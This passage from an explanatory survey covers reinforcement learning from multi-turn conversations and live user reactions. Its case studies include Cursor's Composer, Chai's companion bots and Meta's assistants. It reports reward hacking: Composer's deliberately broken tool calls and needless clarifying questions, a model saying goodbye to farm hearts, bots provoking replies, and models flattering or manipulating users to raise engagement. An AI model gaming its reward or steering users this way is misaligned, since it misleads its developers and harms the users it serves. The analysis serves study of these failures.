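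The reward did not specify how to bargain, but the model's tactics changed with training. When dividing books, hats and balls, it revealed its own valuations in 57% of conversations after training, down from 71%, and used what its partner had disclosed in 91%, up from 83%. As a recruiter, it revealed its private priorities in 11% of conversations, down from 25%. These tactics are normal in a negotiation. The researchers did not report the same counts for γ = 0, so credit for later messages may not be the cause of the changes. The results do show that a policy rewarded only for the outcome can learn to manage what the other party knows, even if it never writes more than one reply at a time in training.

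The reward here also reflected only one side's interests, since a seller earns more when the buyer pays more. Similarly, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* includes a test in which a car dealer's reward is the sale price. In this literature, "better outcomes" means better by the developer's chosen measure, which may differ from the user's.

### When later turns add little

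A conversation that gives the model no new information is less worth training on. But two groups that trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems reached opposite conclusions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that single-turn training made models tend to repeat their wrong answers. On about 70% of the problems that their single-turn model got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times. Training over several turns, with only "try again" as feedback, raised multi-turn accuracy by up to 14% and preserved single-turn performance.

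Liu and colleagues at Tencent, whose shared-score method is described above, objected to the comparison because the multi-turn model had received feedback between its five attempts, while the single-turn model had made independent attempts without being told that an answer was wrong. They tested both kinds of model with eight attempts, both with feedback and independently. The two kinds did about equally well with feedback, but the multi-turn models did worse on independent attempts. The gap was smaller when the training reward fell with each extra turn, as one would expect if the shared score gives a model too little incentive to answer correctly the first time.

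The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. The Tencent group reports testing at a sampling temperature of zero, which normally makes a model give the same output every time, so its eight independent attempts may have amounted to one. If they did, the single-turn model's similar scores with and without feedback would mean that it rarely corrected itself, which is what the other group saw. Grade-school problems also leave less room for improvement than the competition-style problems in the "try again" experiments.

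The Tencent group's explanation is that a maths problem is a complete-information task, because the first message contains everything needed to solve it and an earlier wrong attempt adds almost nothing. They argue that most multi-turn reasoning is like this. The description fits poorly when a user wants help with an article but hasn't yet mentioned the tone or the audience. The model can't work out those details by reasoning, but it can ask for them, and CollabLLM's gains came from tasks designed around this kind of missing information.

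### Noise, cost and instability

Estimates of Q are noisy, and reducing the noise takes a lot of computation or memory. REFUEL generates two complete conversations to get one comparison, and CollabLLM may simulate six further turns to score one reply. The extra model in proximal policy optimization takes so much memory that Gao and colleagues left that algorithm out of their comparison.

IterPO avoids simulation by learning from logs, but its estimates are reliable only for replies like those in the logs. If the deployed policy nearly always answers a complaint in the same way, the data contain little information about what would follow a different answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting data with a more varied policy, but training must then correct for the difference between that policy and the one being improved. The starting model also has to succeed sometimes, because if every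 negotiation fails, every reply gets the same target of zero.

Results can get worse as training goes on. On the task with five project issues, IterPO scored 0.65 on new scenarios at its best round but 0.51 after the last. Single-turn training's score fell from 0.58 to 0.36 on the task of dividing books, hats and balls. Proximal policy optimization over whole conversations ended within 0.04 of the untrained model's score on all six tasks. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with fixed questions, adding future credit while keeping the dataset's earlier turns cut the win rate on one dataset from 70% to 34%. Apart from the study with online workers, these results depend on simulated partners, who may not react as people do.

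### Judging a whole conversation

Several of these methods assume that a reward model can score a finished conversation. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual training data are badly suited to this. Most pairs in common preference datasets are either single-turn or differ only in the last turn, because people find comparing two long conversations slow and tiring.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what is missing. Split the score of a conversation into a part that depends only on the history h and a part that also depends on the last reply a:

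r(h, a) = b(h) + d(h, a)

When two conversations share a history, b(h) cancels and their scores differ by d(h, a) − d(h, a′). The reward model could therefore add any amount to the score for any history without fitting the data worse. This doesn't affect single-turn training, which compares replies to the same history. But two conversations that diverged at the second turn have different histories by the fifth, so the difference in their scores includes b(h) − b(h′), which the annotators' choices don't constrain. REFUEL makes such comparisons whenever it branches before the last turn. A reward model may still score histories reasonably based on what it learned about last replies, but this kind of data can't correct it if it rewards, say, a history full of flattery.

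Li and colleagues generate the missing pairs with a model. They take the opening of an existing conversation and have Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant for up to five more turns, twice. In one version the assistant answers normally. In the other, they alter each user message before the assistant receives it, so the reply misses part of what the user asked. The transcript keeps the original messages, so the conversation stays coherent but is slightly worse at every turn. The researchers can then label it as the worse one without asking anyone to compare the two.

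They added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. To test it, they had another model write two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and used the reward model to pick which one to continue with. Gemini preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and its preference generally grew with the number of candidates. Gemini also wrote the added training data, so some of this preference may reflect a match with its own standards. The artificial flaws are failures to follow instructions, so the pairs don't train a reward model to detect when an assistant has misled a user who ends the conversation pleased.

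## Rewards computed from the user's next message

Many users grade a reply without being asked. They write "perfect, thanks" or "that's not what I meant", and a developer can turn that message into a score for the reply before it. If f is the rule that does this, the reward at turn t is

rₜ = f(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the history, aₜ the reply and uₜ₊₁ the user's next message. The rule can be as crude as a word count, or it can be a language model that reads the exchange and decides whether the user is satisfied.

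Suppose γ = 0, so the reply gets credit for this one score and for nothing after it. Different users will answer the same reply differently, so what training raises is the average over possible next messages u′:

r̄(s, a) = Σ P(u′ | s, a) · f(s, a, u′)

With ordinary multi-turn reward, the user's response probabilities P(u′ | s, a) affect a reply's credit only through later rewards, so setting γ to 0 removes their effect. When the reward is computed from the user's next message, these probabilities affect the immediate reward. The model can therefore raise a reply's score by changing what the user writes next, and no choice of γ removes that incentive.

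In the resignation letter example, f could be 1 if the user thanks the model, −1 if she complains and 0 otherwise. If 30% of users in her position say thanks and 20% complain after the advice to sleep on it, the cautious reply averages 0.1. If 70% say thanks and 5% complain after "you are brave, press send", the cheerleading reply averages 0.65. The cheerleading reply now scores higher before the model writes a second answer, whereas in the earlier version of this example it needed points from the second answer to overtake the cautious one.

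So this case lies between single-turn and multi-turn training: credit crosses one user message and stops. In the mole example, the frightening reply owed its lead to the reward for the reassurance that followed, and a next-message reward with γ = 0 gives it no credit for that. Whether training still favours frightening her depends on f. A reward for cheerful messages counts against it, but a reward for getting any answer at all may well favour it, since frightened people write back. (An overseer who approves a reply only after seeing its effects creates a similar incentive.)

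### Sentiment, laughter and length

Researchers were computing rewards from users' next messages before ChatGPT. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chat models online and collected 14,232 exchanges with people. They computed rewards from the users' reactions, including the sentiment of the next message, the number of words typed and the number of times "ha" appeared. Their algorithm also credited discounted future rewards, so this was multi-turn training with next-message rewards.

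They then trained separate bots on single signals and had paid workers rate them on five seven-point scales. The bot trained on user sentiment had the highest total, 15.4, followed by those trained on words typed (13.7), conversation length (13.6), laughter (13.0), and similarity between the user's words and the bot's (12.4). The margins of error are about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so only the gap between the highest and lowest totals means much. Bots trained on the combined reward without a penalty for drifting from the original model learned to ask a question every turn and fill the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, bots became more cheerful and supportive. They drew better reactions than the original language model, but people didn't rate their quality any higher.

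The result looked worse in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, a follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) that used about 45,000 exchanges. The bot that drew the most positive reactions scored 0.25 on a standardized measure of them, compared with −0.04 for the original language model, but raters gave it 11.3 points in total and the original 16.0. The trained bots repeated themselves more. The researchers attribute this to the limited data, saying that training had narrowed the bots to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Replies that users had upvoted were also not associated with longer conversations than other replies.

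Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, had far more data: 3.1 million messages that people had written to Meta's BlenderBot. They labelled each of the bot's replies good or bad by looking at the next human message, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the history and the reply. At test time the bot drew 20 candidate replies and used the one with the highest predicted score, so the signal affected its behaviour without any further training of the bot itself. (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, had done something similar on a live companion platform.)

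In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost. Crowdworkers judged the comparisons, and GPT-3.5 labelled the replies as controversial or unfriendly.

| What made a reply "good" | Lead over original bot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original bot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user wrote back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
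| Positive sentiment, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Rewarding the bot for getting a reply made the dialogue worse on every measure in the table. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot learned to provoke people into responding one more time, which is a form of influence on the user even though the reward depended only on the next message. They also tried labels based on all the user's later messages but couldn't train an effective classifier on them.

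Crowdworkers preferred the replies produced with the 20-word signal by the widest margin, even though more of them were unfriendly than the original bot's. This is a reason for caution when judging such systems by human preference. The joy signal produced the best-behaved replies of the four, but it still raised the share that GPT-3.5 labelled insincere from 20% to 22.5%.

### Sorting follow-ups into praise and complaint

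Newer methods have a language model read the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used five categories of feedback from earlier work: praise and four kinds of negative feedback (rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information). In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback, and little of it was praise. With the researchers' best prompt, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55% of messages as positive, negative or neither.

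Liu and colleagues found that using these labels to reinforce replies that drew praise and suppress those that drew complaints can make a model worse. The praised exchanges they read suggest a reason. Users tended to praise the model when it didn't refuse an improper request. In one of the two datasets, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to go further. The prompts that led to praise were only slightly more toxic than average, but rewarding praise consistently pushes the model in that direction.

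A next message that doesn't correct the model is even harder to interpret. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on per-user preferences, scores the next message by keywords. The message counts against the model if the user expresses dissatisfaction or repeats a preference, and in its favour if she continues without correcting anything. But a user may also continue because she has given up complaining or because she believed something false.

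*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent while people use it. A judge model reads each reply together with what came next and votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority vote is the reward. If the user's message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses it into a hint, and training moves the model towards what it would have written with the hint in its prompt. Most messages contain no such correction, so the votes and hints complement each other. In simulations, the agent adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

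### Turning corrections into preference pairs

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used corrections without reducing them to a number. They had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Repeated requests with some feedback made up 26.5% of all user messages and 83% of those after the fifth turn. Only 1.25% of user messages were praise.

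For each such correction, a model rewrites the reply that prompted it. If the user asked for a habit plan and then wrote "add some statistics", the rewrite has statistics. The rewrite becomes the preferred reply to the *original* request and the first attempt becomes the rejected one. Training then uses direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the policy itself:

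P(rewrite preferred) = σ( β · [ log(π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)) − log(π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)) ] )

Here a⁺ is the rewrite, a⁻ is the first attempt, π_ref is the model before training, and β sets how sharply training responds to the preference. Fitting this formula makes the rewrite more likely relative to the first attempt, and the update doesn't use a separate reward model. The formula also conditions both replies on a short summary of the user's tastes, drawn from her past conversations.

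Users can ask for something worse in a follow-up, such as a reply with fewer warnings. Jin and colleagues therefore discard a rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original. This protects against harmful requests only to the extent that the reward model detects them, and the model's scores also depend on the user's tastes.

Rewrites helped most clearly in mathematics, where average accuracy on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback there was unusually reliable because it came from simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a wrong solution.

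Evidence from ordinary conversations is mixed. Liu and colleagues had a strong model either revise a criticized reply using the user's complaint or answer the request from scratch. A reward model preferred the revision in 48% of comparisons when the reward model could read the complaint, but in only 19% when it couldn't. Training on revisions improved results on a test of short questions but not on a test of longer, more complex questions.

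Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) blame the AI judges in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They inserted errors into good replies and had models repair them with and without feedback. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without, while a large one fixed 96% and 86%. The gains were similar on complaints from real conversations. But in the real cases where only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, an AI judge picked that reply just 34% to 54% of the time. The real-conversation figures are less certain because the automatic check for whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators.

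They also found that only 48% of the real complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is expressing a personal preference. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, a 2026 paper, extracts such preferences from a shopper's next query and trains the assistant to take them into account one turn earlier.

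### Locating success and failure in tool use

An agent that uses tools may exchange a dozen messages with a customer before anyone can check whether it made the right booking. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the customer's next message to tell the agent's good steps from its bad ones.

Their unit is everything the agent does between two user messages, tool calls included. A simulated customer writes each message and attaches a private label for what it is doing. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1; asking for clarification, challenging a proposal or changing one's mind counts as −1; a vague message counts as 0. The software compares this number across several attempts at the same task, at the same point in the conversation, to get a reaction advantage. The total is

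A = A_outcome + 0.5 · A_reaction

A_reaction applies only to the segment immediately before the reaction, but the training as a whole is multi-turn because A_outcome, which comes from a check of the final database, applies to the whole conversation.

On nine customer-service tests, adding rewards based on user reactions raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Most of the gain came from telecom support, which was not among the reinforcement learning tasks. Telecom customers carry out steps on their own phones, so they often report in their next message whether the last instruction worked. In a single-run comparison with the smaller model, assigning each reaction to the wrong segment or randomizing its sign eliminated the gain, and reversing the signs cut average success to 15%.

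The share of positive reactions rose from 70% to 83% during training. An agent could achieve that by serving customers better or by learning what makes them agreeable. The database check limits the second, because a wrong booking counts as a failure even if the customer is pleased. To limit such reward hacking, Zhao and colleagues also kept the weight on reactions at 0.5, which they say reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

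### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

A language model can often correct itself after the user complains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train the model without a judge, a reward model or a rewritten reply.

1. The model replies to the history s, and the software records the probability of each token in the reply.
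2. The user writes the next message, u′.
3. The software adds u′ to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. It then computes the probability that the same model would now give to each token of the *same* reply.
4. The change in log-probability is that token's advantage.

If yᵢ is the i-th token of the reply, then

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | s, u′, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

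Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With the objection in the prompt, "YES" is still a good way to begin, but a comma after it is not. Using invented numbers, if the probability of "YES" rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and that of the comma falls from 0.8 to 0.1, their advantages are +0.15 and −2.1. The update therefore slightly reinforces the answer and discourages the extra words, whereas a score of −1 for the whole reply would have discouraged both.

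On average, this update moves the model's ordinary predictions towards its predictions in hindsight. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model is its own teacher. The advantages tend to be near zero if the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, such as when a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4.

For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues took a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. It had 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up, which yielded about 50,000 examples of a history, a reply and a next message. They also trained one model on the same amount of randomly chosen WildChat data. The table gives scores before and after training for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3:

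| Test | 4B model | 8B model | 8B model, random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

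Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, improved by at most 1.8 points on any test. Ordinary training on the logged replies cut the smaller Qwen model's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains don't come from imitating those replies. The method's only clear decline was on ArenaHard's maths and coding questions, for the smaller model and for the larger one trained on random chats. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest the method works best if a model can reliably interpret the follow-up. None of these tests measures whether the model flatters or manipulates anyone.

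### Does it maximize what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that self-distillation implicitly maximizes the user's latent reward, meaning how much she values a reply, which nobody observes directly. They call the assumptions idealized. The first is that the user picks her next message in proportion to how common it is and how much reward it brings:

P(u′ | s, a) = p(u′ | s) · e^(r(s, a, u′)) / Z(s, a)

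Here p(u′ | s) is how likely the message is before anyone knows the reply, and Z(s, a) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second assumption is that the model in hindsight follows Bayes' rule, so that π(a | s, u′) is proportional to π(a | s) · P(u′ | s, a). The third is that the value of a reply, r(s, a), is the average of r(s, a, u′) over the messages the user might write. Then the advantage of a whole reply, averaged over those messages, is

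average of log( P(u′ | s, a) / p(u′ | s) ) = r(s, a) − log Z(s, a)

The right-hand side is the user's reward minus log Z, which can't be ignored when comparing replies because Z depends on the reply. Suppose that, whatever the user writes next, one reply is worth 10 to her and another is worth −10. Then log Z is 10 for the first and −10 for the second, so both get an advantage of zero.

The idealized method rewards the quantity on the left-hand side, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the user's messages after this reply and her messages in general. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it doesn't depend on whether the messages are friendly. If thanks and complaints are equally common overall, a reply that 90% of users thank the model for and a reply that 90% complain about both get a reward of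 0.37. Under these assumptions, training favours replies that strongly affect the next message, whether the effect is good or bad.

The assumption about Bayes' rule also conflicts with the "YES or NO only" example. Suppose the model is equally likely to give the long answer or a bare "YES", and half of users object to the long answer but only 1% to the short one. By Bayes' rule, an objection raises the probability of the long answer from 50% to 98%, so the long answer gets a *positive* advantage. The real method gets the sign right because its prompt presents the user's message as guidance for a better answer rather than as a clue to what the answer was. The experiments therefore don't depend on the proof and can't support it.

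The reply may also change the user. In the proof, the reward behind her next message can depend on the reply, so it reflects what she values after reading it. The user with the resignation letter was undecided before the cheerleading reply. Afterwards she writes, "Sent it! You were right." With that message in the prompt, the model will probably assign its encouragement a higher probability than before, and the update will reinforce it. The update reflects her approval now, but not whether she would have approved beforehand or will next month.

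Carroll and colleagues argue that standard alignment methods, which assume fixed preferences, can reward changes like this one. A change in the user's beliefs causes the same problem. If the model confidently tells a user something false and she thanks it, her message contains no sign of the error, and the model that rescores the reply is the same one that made the mistake.

Using the model as its own judge may offer some protection, since a model with decent values could discount a follow-up that asks for flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt for this purpose, but didn't test this. They also warn that users may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking replies, and that the method alone can't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

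### Logged chats and live chats

How much influence this kind of training can reward depends on where the conversations come from. In the benchmark experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies long before. The Qwen and Olmo models learned from users' reactions to somebody else's words, and nothing they learned could change those reactions. (Strictly, the update should also correct for the difference between the models, but the logs don't include the probabilities this would require.)

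Training on logged conversations can still reinforce influence that has already happened. If GPT-4 talked a user into something and she thanked it, the model being trained may become more likely to produce the words that persuaded her. But it can't try a new way of persuading people and be rewarded when it works.

Jin and colleagues' data weakened even this link. They kept the users' messages from WildChat but had a Llama model write new replies to fit around them, so the users were reacting to text that was no longer in the training data. The users' corrections still indicated what they wanted, but not how they would have reacted to the new replies.

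When training on live chats, the model replies, waits for the user's next message, updates, and replies again. Replies that users endorse become more common, and the training data includes people's reactions to the model's latest behavior. *MIMESIS* (2026) sets up a similar loop with a simulated user, turns that user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies, and combines these with a multi-turn reward for completing the task.

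Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested live training with simulated users. With a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained model beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. When the experimenters reversed the user's taste after 250 interactions, the model adapted. In another run, the model learned to leave out filler praise, so the method can reduce flattery if users object to it. But the simulated users were told to comment only on how well a reply matched their profiles, and their preferences changed only when the experimenters changed them, so the tests couldn't show whether a model trained this way would learn to change users' preferences itself.

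## Training on live users in deployed products

Some companies log how users react to a deployed model, turn those reactions into rewards, update the model, test it and serve the new version to those users within hours. Unlike training on old logs, this loop can reinforce new ways of influencing users.

Live users normally react to only one reply per message. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes a workaround for agents. The software restores a copy of the user's workspace, the agent attempts the same task several more times, and a language model scores those attempts against a rubric built from the user's one comment. The user never sees the extra attempts, so the scores estimate what she would have thought of them. Companies with heavy traffic can instead average feedback from very many users.

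### Cursor's autocomplete and coding agent

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its training with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that she accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

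0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

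In 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs a set of coding tests and deploys the new version if it finds no significant regression.

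Speed matters because the policy gradient has to be computed from replies written by the policy being updated. Jackson and colleagues say training on an older version's replies would raise the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They report an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version. With the new one, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The researchers give no underlying rates or margins of error, and faster replies may account for some of the drop in complaints. (On the companion app Chai, Irvine and colleagues found that one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%.)

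A dissatisfied follow-up is a signal from the user's next message. Whether an edit persists can depend on several later turns, since the user may ask the agent to redo it. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the reward uses exactly these two measures.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, and Composer learned to make deliberately broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

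Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of succeeding at a task, and success earns 1 while failure earns −1. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call adds nothing to the update. The update makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

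The other hack was to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Part of the reward was based on the edits Composer made, so asking let it avoid a penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became the worse choice. Monitoring showed that the share of replies containing edits was falling, so the team changed the reward function to stabilize it.

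An immediate reward is enough to produce Composer's hack, without credit across turns. If a risky edit averages −0.2 and a question scores 0, single-turn training favours the question. Zhang and colleagues showed with their football example that credit across turns can also favour a clarifying question, because of the better answer it leads to.

Now suppose the question also gets full credit for the next turn. If the user's answer doesn't help and the model makes the same risky edit, the question's total is −0.2, no better than editing right away. If the answer raises the edit's average reward to 0.3, the question deserves its credit. A question that doesn't improve the edit avoids the penalty only if the model never makes the edit, because it keeps asking or the user gives up. Multi-turn credit would therefore weaken the hack without ruling it out. Cursor's explanation, that the model wasn't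 punished for code it didn't write, fits single-reply credit better, but the team doesn't disclose how many earlier turns get credit for a reward, so it's unclear which scheme it used.

Longer tasks make credit harder to assign. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between user messages, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly changes a reward based on that result. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the faulty turn and trained the model, for that turn only, towards the probabilities it produced with the hint in its context. This resembles the hindsight method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, but uses a hint instead of the user's next message.

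### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get work done and notice when it isn't done, so each hack effectively becomes a bug report. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano also says that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to raise its reward.

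The argument depends on a condition that Jackson and colleagues state: raising the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want. In both hacks, the reward didn't capture this. Users whose task ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but Cursor's software had discarded those examples. The team noticed the clarifying questions because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. Live use can produce signs of cheating, but developers have to measure the right thing to notice them.

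Users also can't report a harm they don't see. A programmer may keep an edit with a security flaw because she hasn't noticed it, or keep a clumsy one because rewriting it is more trouble than leaving it. Both edits count as successes because they persist. Other coding products rely on similar measures. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for Copilot's edit suggestions and tests the most promising on live traffic, tracking how often users accept or hide the suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% rise in characters that users accepted and retained.

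In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a model to produce the code that programmers finally leave in the file. Their system, which they tested at Tencent Cloud, records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer moves on, it extracts the code now between those two sections and uses a language model to trim it to the length of one suggestion. Training on this data raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%.

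Dong and colleagues argue that users correct the model's mistakes because they're responsible for the result. This is reasonable for professional work, and training on those corrections offers some protection against flattery, since pleasing a programmer doesn't improve the code she leaves behind. But any flaw she misses becomes part of the training target.

A/B tests have another weakness when users adapt to the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its measured performance by getting users to send prompts it handles well, without improving on any given prompt. For example, if people learn to give a coding agent only easy jobs, more of its edits will persist.

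### Engagement on a companion app

Users may also like what harms them, and this is more likely when the product is conversation. Chai Research began selecting replies by users' reactions before Cursor's systems existed. Its app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and had millions of daily users in 2023. Irvine and colleagues wanted to make those bots more engaging.

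The researchers trained small reward models to predict whether the conversation would continue, whether the user would press a button to get a different reply, and whether she would give the reply a high star rating. The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model that they had tuned on novels and other literature. For each message it wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers did not train the chatbot on these rewards, but they described selecting replies this way as a first step towards doing so.

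A 30-day test compared three reward models with a version that had none:

| The reward model predicts that the user… | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins in the last column are about 4.5 points. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Choosing replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but did the least to bring people back a month later, so conversation length and one-month retention are not interchangeable measures, even for the company. Star ratings were less useful because 84% of them were the maximum.

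The label for continuing worked best when a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages, so it also measured slightly more than the user's immediate answer. None of the outcomes in the table distinguishes a user who enjoys the app from one who feels unable to stop using it.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han and colleagues went further at Meta and trained the assistant itself on predicted heart reactions, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions on live users:

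| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is relative, with hearts rising from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye, in one case in reply to a greeting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model can learn the goodbye hack from single-turn reward, because the farewell itself gets the high score.

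Here users' reactions improved while other measures got worse. Safety scores fell in both versions, and the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues found the needless goodbyes by examining replies, not from a fall in hearts. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because that score comes from a model trained on annotators' choices, and the researchers doubt that annotators and users want the same things. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users often come for a warm reply and may not find out for a long time that advice was bad.

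A second Meta team was more cautious about such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores long answers above questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team links this bias to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. They used these predictions only to help choose example replies for an earlier stage of training, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

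Cursor's reward led its model to ask too many clarifying questions, while the thumbs-up predictions at Meta undervalued them. In both cases, the reward for asking a question didn't reflect how useful the answer would be.

Nie and colleagues used single-turn training with fixed conversation histories and a reward based mainly on annotators' preferences. The reward model trained on user traffic scored replies from one version, V12, above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but in the live test use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had overfitted to the reward model, and it now aims to keep this win rate below 65%. The live test could detect a loss of engagement, but a version that raised engagement by making people dependent would have passed.

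The team judged each release by a week of engagement, and the best ones raised use per active user by up to 19.4%. This measure includes effects on later turns and days, even though no single reply got credit for them during training.

### Rewarding a mental-health chatbot for return visits

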